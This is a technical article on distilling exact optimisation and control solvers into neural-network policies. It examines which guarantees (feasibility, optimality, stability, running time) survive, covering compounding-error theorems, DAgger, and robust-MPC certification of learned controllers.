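# Which guarantees survive when an exact solver is distilled into a learned policy

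## What an exact solver guarantees and what copying it into a network means

An exact solver is an algorithm with a proof that its answer is correct for every valid input. Transport firms, factories and energy companies use such solvers for planning, and engineers use related methods to control machines in real time. Many of these algorithms take seconds or minutes when a decision is needed in milliseconds, so engineers often run the solver in advance on many examples and train a neural network to reproduce its answers. This training is called distillation, and the resulting network, which maps a state or a problem directly to an action or a solution, is called a learned policy. The proof covers only the solver's algorithm, so someone has to establish each property again for the network.

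For example, one machine has to run three jobs that take 2, 3 and 7 hours, and the aim is to minimize the sum of their finishing times. Doing the shortest job first gives finishing times of 2, 5 and 12, a sum of 19, and no other order does better. The 3-hour job also has a deadline at hour 6, which this order meets with an hour to spare.

### Three kinds of solver

Dynamic programming works backwards from the end. A state holds everything about the present that matters for later decisions, and for each state the solver computes the lowest cost still to come, using the Bellman recursion

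V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + V(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a and s′ is the state that follows. (Where chance plays a part, the average of V over the possible next states takes the place of V(s′).) In the scheduling problem a state is the set of finished jobs. Once the 2-hour job is done, the choice is between 5 + 12 = 17 and 9 + 12 = 21, so the table holds 17 for that state. At the start the three possible first jobs lead to totals of 19, 20 and 28. Every state has an entry, so the solver acts optimally from anywhere, even from a state that an earlier mistake produced. The trouble is size. Three jobs make 8 sets, and 30 jobs make more than a billion. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes how both the computation and the storage quickly become intractable as states gain dimensions, a problem that goes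 by the name of the curse of dimensionality.

Branch and bound suits problems with whole-number or yes-or-no decisions, such as which truck visits which customer. The solver splits the possible answers into parts and computes a lower bound for each part, a cost that no answer in it can beat. The bound usually comes from an easier version of the problem that drops the whole-number requirement. If a part's bound is no lower than the cost of the best answer so far, the solver discards the whole part. Suppose it has already found the order that costs 19 and is now considering the two orders that begin with the 7-hour job. All three jobs would finish at hour 7 or later, so the sum would be at least 21, and the solver can discard both orders without working out the cost of either. *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues,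 2024) explains that the search ends when the cost of the best answer equals the smallest remaining lower bound, or when time runs out. If time runs out first, the optimal cost still lies between those two numbers.

Model predictive control (MPC) runs a physical system by measuring its state at each step, planning a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applying only the first input and then planning again. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) uses two connected water tanks as a test case, with the water levels as the state and the pump as the input. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) treats MPC as truncated dynamic programming, in which the controller minimises cost over a few steps and uses an estimate for all later costs. With a short horizon, a plan that looks good may lead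 to a state from which the system can't stay within its limits. Designers often address this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a region around the target where a simple backup controller can keep the system within its limits for ever. For nonlinear systems the solver may find only a local optimum, so the guarantees people want from MPC concern limits and stability more than lowest cost.

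### The guarantees, and how each can fail alone

An answer is feasible if it obeys every hard constraint, and optimal if no other feasible answer costs less. The order 3, 2, 7 meets the deadline but costs 3 + 5 + 12 = 20, while the shortest-first order costs 19, so 3, 2, 7 is feasible but not optimal. If the deadline moves to hour 4, the shortest-first order is no longer allowed and the lowest feasible cost rises to 20. So a learned policy that appears to beat a proven optimum must have broken a constraint.

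Bounded suboptimality, a weaker property than optimality, means that the cost stays within a stated percentage of the best on every input. The usual measure is the optimality gap, which is 1/19, or about 5%, for the order costing 20 when the best costs 19. A solver that stops branch and bound early can still bound its gap, because it has the lower bound. An average gap of 5% over a thousand test problems doesn't limit the gap on each problem, and one of them may be off by 80%.

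Completeness matters most in planning and search. A complete planner finds a solution whenever one exists. With the deadline at hour 4, a rule that always starts the shortest job finds no legal schedule, although one exists. Such a planner can be incomplete even if every plan it returns is correct.

Two more guarantees, stability and recursive feasibility, apply to the closed loop, where each action changes the next state. Stability means that the system returns to its target and stays near it after small disturbances. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard proof, which uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches the target. Recursive feasibility means that if the MPC problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step. Obeying the limits at one instant does not ensure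 this. For example, a car moving at full speed a metre from a wall has not yet hit it but can no longer stop in time. Neither property implies the other, since a system can circle its target forever within its limits, or settle on the target after overshooting a limit on the way.

The argument that gives MPC both properties starts with a plan that obeys every limit and ends in the terminal set. After the controller applies the first input, the remaining inputs, followed by one from the backup controller, form a shifted plan. If the model is accurate, this plan is feasible, so the next problem has at least one solution. With a suitably chosen terminal cost, the shifted plan also has a lower cost than the old one, by at least the cost of the step just taken. The optimal cost therefore falls from step to step and can serve as the Lyapunov function. The argument requires a complete feasible plan,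 so it does not apply to a network that outputs only the first input.

The last guarantee is bounded running time, which means that the answer arrives within a period known in advance. Solvers often lack it. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, tested their branch-and-bound solver SCIP on linear problems with whole-number variables that earlier releases had solved. In 158 of 1,046 runs, the new version did not solve the problem within the 90-minute limit. Long computing times and the difficulty of certifying a time limit in advance are also among the obstacles to using MPC in practice, according to *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023).

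The word "exact" also needs qualifying. Virtually all solvers of SCIP's kind compute with rounded numbers and tolerate tiny violations, as Hojny and colleagues point out, so they cannot rule out accumulated rounding errors. SCIP 10 added a mode without tolerances for linear problems. It can also write a certificate, a file that lets a separate program check the claimed result without solving the problem again. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) found that the overwhelming majority of the ordinary solver's decisions held up in exact arithmetic, but that the solver sometimes discarded part of the search because of a solution that slightly broke a constraint. Such errors leave a small gap in the solver's proof, while a learned policy starts with no proof at all.

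### Why engineers distil solvers, and how

The most common reason to copy a solver into a network is speed. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) distilled an MPC controller for a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm and has to swing up and balance. The solver could make about 1.4 decisions a second, while the network made 1,000.

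Using a network can also save memory. For linear systems with quadratic costs, engineers can compute the whole control law in advance and store it as linear pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, according to Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. Running the solver on a small chip instead requires heavy algebra and enough room for the solver's program, two of the obstacles that *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes. Networks can be much smaller. Those in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) took up between 536 bytes and 7.5 kilobytes of permanent memory on a 128 MHz microcontroller.

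Engineers generate problem instances or states that resemble those expected in use, run the solver on each one, and store the pairs of input and answer. They then adjust the network's weights until its outputs are close to the stored answers, typically by minimising the squared difference for continuous actions or a classification error for discrete ones. The network then runs without the solver. This method is called behaviour cloning when the training states are those the solver itself visited. A network trained this way is exposed to distribution shift, because its errors lead it to states the solver never visited, where further errors can compound. A common extension, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), addresses this by letting the partly trained network act, running the solver on the states the network reached, adding those answers to the data and training again.

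Some of the solver's quality is lost before training starts, because solving every instance to proven optimality takes a lot of computation and engineers may settle for less. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) let the solver stop at an optimality gap of 2% on a problem of assigning patients to physicians. The resulting labels took roughly half as much computation as near-optimal ones and were about as good. The trade is sensible, but the network then copies, at best, a solver that is within 2% of optimal.

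Conflicting labels do more damage. A nonlinear solver may find different local optima from nearly identical states. De Baecke and colleagues explain that training on squared error averages these solutions, so the policy follows neither. If half the labels for a pendulum are hard pushes to the left and half are equally hard pushes to the right, the squared error is smallest when the policy doesn't push at all.

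The approximation error is the difference between the solver's action and the network's in the same state. Wang and colleagues note that keeping it small does not in general guarantee constraint satisfaction or stability. One reason is that optimal solutions often sit exactly on a limit, such as full throttle or a deadline only just met, where any error in the wrong direction is a violation. Bertsekas gives an example from games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has a network that can pick a move instantly, but the program searches ahead at each turn because the network's moves are too inaccurate to play directly.

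Distillation often gives up guarantees about the answer, but it tends to improve the guarantee on running time. A standard feed-forward network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, easy or hard, so its evaluation time is fixed and engineers can measure it in advance. Schoellig and colleagues list constant running time, along with speed, among the main reasons to approximate MPC. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, the standard deviation of the running time on a microcontroller stayed below 24 nanoseconds, which is fewer than four clock cycles. Networks that build a route or a schedule one item at a time need more steps for larger problems, but the number of steps for a given size is usually still predictable.

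Suppose a network trained on thousands of solved schedules is given the same three jobs, with the deadline at hour 6. It correctly puts the 2-hour job first but swaps the other two. The finishing times are now 2, 9 and 12, with a sum of 23, so the gap is 4/19, or 21%. (Some papers divide by the larger number and would report 17%; Scavuzzo and colleagues define one measure of each kind.) The 3-hour job finishes at hour 12, six hours late. This single wrong choice makes the schedule both suboptimal and infeasible, but the output is still a list of three jobs, in the same form as the right answer. Anyone who knows the deadline can detect the late job by adding up the hours. Detecting the lost optimality requires the optimal sum of 19 or a good lower bound, which the solver was there to provide.

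### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem covers every input that meets its assumptions, including inputs that nobody has tested. Alsmeier and colleagues, for instance, prove that their network inherits recursive feasibility and stability from an MPC controller, given sufficiently smooth dynamics and a bound on the approximation error, among other conditions. If a worn gearbox takes the real machine outside those conditions, the theorem no longer applies to it.

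Exhaustive verification proves by computation that a trained network satisfies a property for every input in a stated region. It needs no theory of the training process. The proof applies only to that set of weights, so engineers have to run the verification again after retraining.

A guarantee from sampling applies only to the distribution sampled. Engineers draw random inputs, count the failures and conclude, for example, that "with 99% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn this way pass". Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, validated a learned controller in a similar way with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can stray from the true average. How useful such a result is depends on what the proof requires. The stability theorem of Wang and colleagues requires a cost bound that holds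 for all states in a region, and they state that a bound for most of them does not establish stability by itself. At 1,000 decisions a second, a failure rate of one in a thousand means about one failure every second, provided the states met in use resemble the sampled ones; otherwise the rate is unknown.

An experiment shows only how a network performs on its test set. Suppose a scheduling network has an average gap of 1% on 10,000 instances. If none of those instances had a tight deadline, a swap like the one above would have slightly increased the average gap without breaking any constraint, and the experimenters would have had no sign that the network ignores deadlines.

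## Theorems on how imitation errors grow over time

In a simple example, the state is a single number x and the next state is x′ = 1.2x + u, where u is the action. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20% a step. The solver outputs u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x, so deviations halve at every step.

Suppose a network copies this rule but its action is always too large by 0.001. Then x′ = 0.5x + 0.001, and the state settles at 0.002, so the deviation never exceeds twice the approximation error. Suppose a second network learns the slope +0.05 instead of −0.7. Its action is wrong by 0.75|x|, which is at most 0.00075 on the training data because the solver kept the state within 0.001 of zero. Its training error is therefore smaller than the first network's, but in closed loop it gives x′ = 1.25x, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 70 after 50 steps.

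The training error did not reveal this growth because it is measured only on states the solver visits. The growth of small mistakes in closed loop is called compounding error. Theorems show linear, quadratic or exponential growth in the number of steps, depending on the setting.

### Quadratic growth, and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. A task lasts T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the policy π disagrees with the solver π* with probability ε, averaged over the states the solver visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

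J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Until the first disagreement, the policy visits the same states as the solver, so the training error ε still applies, and the chance of any disagreement in T steps is at most Tε. After a disagreement, the policy may reach states the solver never visited. The training error doesn't measure how it performs there, so the proof assumes the worst case, an extra cost of 1 at every remaining step, which totals at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound, T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 10 out of a possible 100. If each mistake added cost only at the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be at most 0.1.

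No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a vehicle has to choose between two roads at the first step, and the wrong one costs 1 at every step from then on. A policy that picks the wrong road with probability Tε and otherwise copies the solver perfectly has an average error of ε and an expected extra cost of T²ε.

More data of the same kind may not help. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a driving game in which a cloned policy had nearly the same error on held-out data as on its training data. It still failed three or four times a lap, no matter how much data it was trained on.

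Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger to collect the missing states. With a solver as the expert, it works as follows:

1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy run the system and record the states it reaches. In early rounds the solver may choose some of the actions, so that the data don't fill up with the states of a very bad policy.
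3. Add these states, with the solver's actions for them, to the data, train a new policy on everything and repeat from step 2.
4. After the last round, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The better bound depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the solver takes over immediately afterwards. In the three-job schedule without its deadline, the worst single mistake is to start with the 7-hour job, which raises the best possible sum from 19 to 28, so u is 9. To derive the bound, start with a run in which the policy takes all T steps. Hand the last step to the solver, then the last two, and so on until the solver takes every step. Each change matters only if policy and solver disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up the changes gives

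J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the error on the policy's own states. If the solver can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly. If a mistake can be irreversible, as on the wrong road above, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger is designed to make that ε small. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies the linear bound, up to a constant. The ε in this result is the lowest average error that any policy of the chosen type could reach on all the collected states, so it stays large if the network is too simple to copy the solver there. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped training problem with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. Bagnell writes that the method works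 well in practice even where this condition fails, and that the good policy need not be the last one. Even where the theorem applies, it limits only the expected cost, so a policy can meet the bound and still break a hard constraint on some runs.

In one of their experiments, the expert was a planner that played Super Mario Bros. near-optimally, with full access to the game's internal state. The learned policy had to choose the buttons from features of the screen image. When trained only on the planner's own runs, the policy stopped improving as data accumulated, and Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of getting away from one. With DAgger, the policy learned to free Mario and travelled about 3,000 units per stage, where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

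Labelling all these extra states is tedious for a human expert. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, used a variant of DAgger in which someone marks by hand the moment when each failed run needed a correction, and they tested fewer settings because of the labour. An automatic solver can label any state using only computing time. The pendulum controller of De Baecke and colleagues, at 1.4 decisions a second, would need about 20 hours to label 100,000 states on one machine, and the work is easy to split across several. The main exception is a state with no feasible plan, such as the car at full speed a metre from the wall, because the solver then has no correct action for the policy to copy.

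### Discrete actions and the logarithmic loss

For discrete actions, plain cloning does better than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. The paper shows that, for deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, the extra cost of cloning grows at most linearly with the number of steps. It also shows that online methods such as DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies.

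A counting argument for the simplest case shows why the factor of T disappears. If there are a million candidate policies, one of which is the solver's, then a candidate that disagrees with the solver somewhere in a fraction p of runs has probability (1 − p)^n of matching all n recorded runs. With 10,000 recorded runs, the chance that any candidate with p above about 0.2% matches them all is less than 1%, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000. A policy that matches them all therefore very likely disagrees with the solver in at most about 0.2% of runs, and the loss in each of those is at most T. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but it starts from the error per step, while the counting argument bounds the error per run directly.

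This is encouraging for problems such as choosing the next customer or job, provided that the network can represent the solver's policy and has enough data. The Super Mario policy could not match its planner, which had information missing from the screen.

The quadratic and linear bounds are not useful for continuous actions such as a motor torque. They count any difference from the solver's action as an error, and a network that outputs real numbers almost never matches the solver exactly, so it is counted as wrong at almost every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner sees n exact samples of a function with bounded slope. The learner can get within about 1/n of the function on average, yet its expected rate of inexact answers remains 100%.

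### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The system x′ = 1.2x + u is unstable without control, so a poor copy of the expert can let its state diverge. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns systems that are stable by themselves. If two copies of such a system start at different points and receive the same actions, the gap between them after t steps is at most Cρ^t times the initial gap, with ρ below 1, and the effect of a difference in actions fades in the same way. The theorem assumes that the system has this property both on its own and under the expert's control, and that the expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner receives only n recorded runs. It doesn't know the dynamics and can't query the expert or try out its policy. Its policy must be smooth and use only the current state. The policy may be deterministic or add random noise, but the noise must have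 the same distribution in every state. An ordinary network with smooth activation functions, trained on squared error, meets these requirements.

Under these assumptions there is a family of problems in which the training error can be as low as about ε_n, a quantity that shrinks as n grows, while the extra cost in closed loop is at least a constant times

1.05^T ε_n

on at least one member of the family, until it reaches a ceiling set by how sharply the policy may bend. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. It makes no difference how the learner uses the data. The theorem covers behaviour cloning, but also offline reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the cost.

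The proof rests on two systems that the learner can't tell apart. With one choice of the numbers in the construction, they are

- System 1: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u and y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v
- System 2: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u and y′ = 0.2y + v

where u and v are the two parts of the action. Each has its own expert, and under that expert both systems follow x′ = 0 and y′ = 0.2y. If the recorded runs start with x = 0, then x stays at 0, both experts play u = −0.6y and v = 0, and the two sets of data are identical.

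Near zero, a smooth policy that fits these data must be roughly u = ax − 0.6y, where the data don't determine the slope a. At each step, this policy multiplies a deviation in x by 1.4 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.9 in System 2. The two factors always differ by 2.3, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, a = −0.25, lets deviations grow by 15% a step in either system, or about 1,100-fold in 50 steps. Both systems are stable without any control, but System 1 is stable only because x and y affect each other, and the copied action −0.6y cancels half of that interaction.

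A learner could recover purely linear rules exactly from a few runs, and x would then stay at zero. The full construction therefore adds a second region, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate. The learner's error there becomes the initial deviation of x from zero.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on this construction, validation loss kept falling while closed-loop error rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tried.

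If the system is unstable without control, the extra cost is at least a constant times 2^T ε_n for every learner restricted to recorded runs, even if its policy is random, discontinuous or has memory. The number of state dimensions the proof requires grows only logarithmically with T.

These worst-case results show that low training error does not guarantee good closed-loop behaviour in general, but a particular cloned controller may still work well.

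### Ways around the lower bound

Better data is the most useful way to limit this growth. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the states in the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out in every direction and the expert stabilises the system, the error from plain cloning of a smooth expert grows only in proportion to T. In the scalar example, data extending to x = 1 would have exposed an action error of 0.75 there, and training would have corrected the slope.

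*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) gives a counterexample in which an unstable direction is missing from the expert's runs. The expert is a control law that cancels the electric field a plasma generates. It needs the positions and velocities of all the particles, whereas the practical controller that copies it has only coarse measurements. The expert's runs contain one wave pattern, and the copy makes a tiny constant error that drives a second, unstable one. Although the field decays exponentially under the expert, it grows roughly like e^(0.257t) under the copy. Making the training error ten times smaller therefore delays the breakdown by only about nine units of time.

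Xia and colleagues also proved that if the error is small on the states the policy itself visits, the growth is at most polynomial in time. Their DAgger-style algorithm kept a simulated one-dimensional plasma stable for longer than cloning did. For linear systems of finite dimension, they showed that cloning alone ensures stability if the expert's states vary in every direction, which agrees with the result on spread-out data.

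Other ways to avoid exponential error growth change the policy. Suppose x′ is either 2x + u or −2x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. Alternating between u = −2x and u = 2x brings the state to exactly zero within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels it. Tossing a coin at each step to choose between them also works eventually. A smooth policy that depends only on the current state can do neither. This may partly explain why diffusion policies succeed. They generate each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so their randomness can differ from state to state. Another popular technique is action chunking, in which the network outputs a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the network receives a new measurement. If the system is stable by itself, deviations fade in the meantime. On the construction above, diffusion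 policies did better than ordinary cloning, and with chunking the exponential growth disappeared.

Robot tasks often lack the stability that action chunking relies on. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small action errors in twelve simulated robot tasks and measured whether the deviations at least doubled or halved over 24 steps. When the robot carried on with its planned actions, deviations clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the states in any set. When a learned policy replanned at every step, each task had between 3 and 88 clearly stable states and hundreds that were not. Most states showed no clear trend, and much of the growth came in the first few steps and then levelled off, so exponential growth was far from universal. But stability requires errors to shrink, and they rarely did under feedback from a cloned policy.

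These policies imitated human or human-derived demonstrations. A solver is a different kind of expert because its action usually depends only on the current state. Zeng and colleagues compared the two kinds. When the expert's action depended only on what the policy could observe, replanning at every step worked best in all four simulated tasks. But with only 100 demonstrations rather than 200 or more, executing four actions at a time did better, which suggests that compounding error matters most when data are scarce. They used diffusion policies throughout, so their results don't contradict the lower bound for simpler policies. The results do suggest that someone copying a solver should try more data before longer action chunks.

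The low-level controller matters too. Many robot policies output a target position, and a simple controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring with a damper. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, showed that for one joint the variance of the position error settles at

σ²α / 2β

where α is the stiffness, β the damping and σ² the strength of the network's random errors. If stiffness doubles and damping stays the same, the network has to halve σ² just to break even. Seo's bound on the chance of failure accordingly depends on the validation loss multiplied by an amplification factor, so a network with a lower loss can have a worse bound. The analysis treats the errors as independent and zero on average. That describes sensor noise better than a wrong slope, which pushes the same way at every step.

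### When the expert is a solver that contains the model

Several assumptions behind the exponential lower bound change when the expert is an MPC solver. The solver may not be smooth, since its action can have a kink where a limit becomes active and can jump where it switches from one local optimum to another. This does not weaken the lower bound, because adding rougher experts to a class of smooth ones cannot make the class easier to copy. The assumption about the imitator usually holds at least approximately, since most distilled controllers are deterministic networks that use only the current state.

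But the learner need not be ignorant of the dynamics, because the solver contains a model of them. In the scalar example, anyone who knows the coefficient 1.2 can work out that the learned slope must lie between −2.2 and −0.2, and can reject +0.05 without a single test run. More generally, Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knows the dynamics can consider only policies that stabilise the system. The extra cost is then at most

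C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ)

times the total action error on the solver's states, where L is the steepest slope of the policy and C and ρ describe how quickly deviations fade under it. For the copy with the constant error of 0.001, C is 1, ρ is 0.5 and L is 0.7, so the factor is 5.4, however long the run. The catch is the search for such policies, which may take a great deal of computation.

Engineers can also use the model to simulate the learned policy and run DAgger, or to label states from the whole operating region, including ones the solver would never visit. So the exponential lower bound applies mainly when engineers train on a solver's stored trajectories and make no further use of the solver or its model. Covering the region evenly is realistic with two or three state variables but not with twenty, where the choice of states matters much more.

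Knowing the model helps only to the extent that the model is accurate. Suppose the learned slope is −0.25, which passes the test above and gives x′ = 0.95x in simulation. If the true coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the real system follows x′ = 1.05x and diverges, while the solver's own rule would still give 0.6x. The learned policy therefore tolerates less model error than the solver does. One remedy is to start from a robust MPC design, whose proof allows for a bounded error in the action, and then show that the network's error stays within that bound.

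## Theorems that carry a controller's guarantees over to its copy

A network that gives the solver's action in every state keeps all of the solver's guarantees, because the closed loop is then the same. Such a network exists for linear MPC, in which the model and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic. The control law is piecewise affine, meaning that the state space divides into regions with flat sides, and within each region the action is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

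Suppose the solver's rule is u = −0.7x, cut off at −1 and 1. A ReLU network consists of units that each output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Two such units reproduce the rule exactly:

u = −1 + max(0, 1 − 0.7x) − max(0, −1 − 0.7x)

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, proved that ReLU networks can represent any linear MPC law in this way. They write the law for each control input as the difference of two convex piecewise affine functions. Each convex function equals the largest of its affine pieces at every point, and a network can find that maximum by comparing one more piece in each layer. With n state variables, each function needs a network with n + 1 units per layer and as many layers as the function has pieces. Networks of HardTanh units, which clip their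 input to between −1 and 1, can also be exact and usually need far fewer layers and units, according to *Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws* (2024). For example, the rule above needs only one HardTanh unit.

### Why training gives only an approximation

Someone who has computed every piece of the control law could set the network's weights by hand. But engineers use networks when the law has too many regions to compute or store, so they train a smaller network on sampled states.

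A trained network can come close to the exact controller. For two masses joined by springs, Karg and Lucia's exact control law had 2,317 regions and took up 692 kilobytes. Their network, with six layers of six units, took up 1.9 kilobytes and needed on average only 1.5% longer to bring the masses to rest. However, it obeyed all the limits from 97.7% as many starting states as the exact controller. For a pendulum on a cart, the figure was 95.1%. Even in a toy problem with five regions, where the networks had the size given by the theorem, Karg and Lucia stopped training once the largest error was below 0.001 and counted that as exact.

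One obstacle is that no efficient algorithm can find the best weights for a ReLU network in every case unless P = NP. Froese and Hertrich (2023) showed in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that training is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and two input variables.

The amount of training data needed is a separate obstacle. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that, whatever the training method, the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error at every point grows exponentially with the number of input variables and layers. With 15 input variables, seven layers and weights of up to 2, guaranteeing an accuracy of about 0.001 would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. This is the worst case when only the network's size is known, and knowledge of the control law can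 help. But the largest error can far exceed the average even in small problems. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a network trained on 1,000 samples of a function of one variable had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19.

### Treating the error as a disturbance

The copy will differ from the solver, so in 2018 Hertneck and colleagues redesigned the solver to tolerate errors of limited size, and used sampling to check the size of the copy's errors. Alsmeier and colleagues use a deterministic bound on the errors instead of sampling.

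The first step is to choose ε, the largest approximation error the design should tolerate. In the system x′ = 1.2x + u, an action that is off by ε moves the next state by at most ε. The effect is the same as if the solver's own action had been applied and a small push from outside had then moved the state. Robust MPC can cope with such pushes because it plans with margins, a technique called constraint tightening. Planned actions stay ε away from the actuator's limits, so the network's action is legal even if it is off by ε. Planned states stay away from their limits by a margin that increases along the horizon, because the system may amplify an early push. The margin n steps ahead is

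r_n = L_u ε (L^n − 1) / (L − 1)

where L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states, and L_u is the corresponding factor for two actions. In the example L is 1.2 and L_u is 1. If ε is 0.01, the margins one, two and three steps ahead are 0.01, 0.022 and 0.0364.

These margins are just large enough for recursive feasibility. If x must not exceed 1, the plan keeps the state three steps ahead at or below 0.9636. The network then acts, and its error pushes the state by up to 0.01. The state that was three steps ahead is now two steps ahead. If the rest of the old plan is followed, the push will have grown to at most 0.01 × 1.2², or 0.0144, by then, so the state there is at most 0.978. This just meets the margin of 0.022 required in the new problem. The same calculation works at every point on the horizon. At the end of the plan, the backup controller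 has to bring every state in a slightly enlarged terminal set back into the terminal set in one step, which puts another limit on ε.

Stability survives in a weaker form. The optimal cost still falls while the state is far from the target, but near it the copy's errors can cancel the decrease, so the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on ε. For example, the copy in the previous section whose action was always 0.001 too large settled at 0.002.

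Any policy that stays within ε of the robust solver inherits recursive feasibility and this form of stability, regardless of how it works. Applying this result to a given network still requires a proof that the network stays within ε of the solver in every state it can reach.

### Bounding the error between training points

Engineers can measure the error at every training point. Between the points, Alsmeier and colleagues bound it using the steepest slopes of the two control laws, known as their Lipschitz constants. Take any state and its nearest training point, a distance d away. Over that distance the solver's action changes by at most L_MPC d and the network's by at most L_NN d. If the error at the training point is at most ε_D, the error at the state is therefore at most

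ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) d.

This stays below ε as long as every state has a training point within the covering radius

δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN).

Their main example is a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations. The controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5 moles per litre. They chose ε = 0.05, a tenth of this range, and ε_D = 0.01. The slopes were 3.1531 for the solver and 3.5 for the network, so the covering radius was 0.04/6.6531, or about 0.006. Each concentration could vary by 0.4, and covering the usable region at this density took 6,417,883 training points, each of which required solving an MPC problem. At the solver's average of 20.73 milliseconds per problem, this would take about 37 hours on one processor thread.

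The number of points grows as (1/δ) to the power of the number of state variables. Halving the radius in the reactor would multiply the number of points by 16, to about 100 million, and raise the time to about 25 days. A similar covering with eight state variables would need at least tens of trillions of points. This limits the method to small systems, although the size of the data set doesn't affect the trained network's speed.

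The finished network had three hidden layers of 32 units. Alsmeier and colleagues ran it and the robust solver from 100 starting states for 160 steps each. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per decision on average, a 35-fold speed-up, and it broke no limit in any of the 16,000 evaluations. Its largest error was 0.00086, almost 60 times smaller than the 0.05 the design allowed. The runs all approached the same target, so many of these evaluations probably tested very similar states. They support the theorem's conditions but add little to a proof meant to cover every state.

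### What the reactor's proof rests on

Two of the conditions are easy to check on the finished network. One limits the error at the training points, which was at most 0.0014, below the permitted 0.01. The other limits the network's slope, which can't exceed the product of the norms of its weight matrices and the slopes of its activation functions. Alsmeier and colleagues scaled the weights down during training whenever this product passed 3.5.

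The solver's slope is less certain. The paper estimates it at 10,000 points, by changing the state slightly and measuring how much the action changes, and uses the largest estimate, 3.1531, for the whole region. The theorem needs an upper bound, but the largest slope in a sample can be smaller than the largest in the region. Because the network fitted its training points more closely than required, the bound of 0.05 still holds for a solver slope of up to about 4.6. If the slope reached 10 somewhere, the proof would guarantee only about 0.08 there.

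The region in which the guarantee applies is also an estimate. It has to be an invariant set, one that the controlled system never leaves despite disturbances. Alsmeier and colleagues started with a grid of 194,481 points and kept 60,626. The grid spacing was 0.02, more than three times the covering radius, and the computation did not prove that the set is invariant between grid points.

The last condition concerns jumps in the action where a nonlinear solver switches from one local optimum to another. A training point on the far side of a jump gives no information about the solver's action at a state on the near side, however close the two are. The theorem therefore requires a nearby training point in the same smooth region. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a dense covering doesn't ensure this, and that engineers have to choose the density by heuristics or tuning. For the reactor,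 Alsmeier and colleagues used the computed radius without adding more training points.

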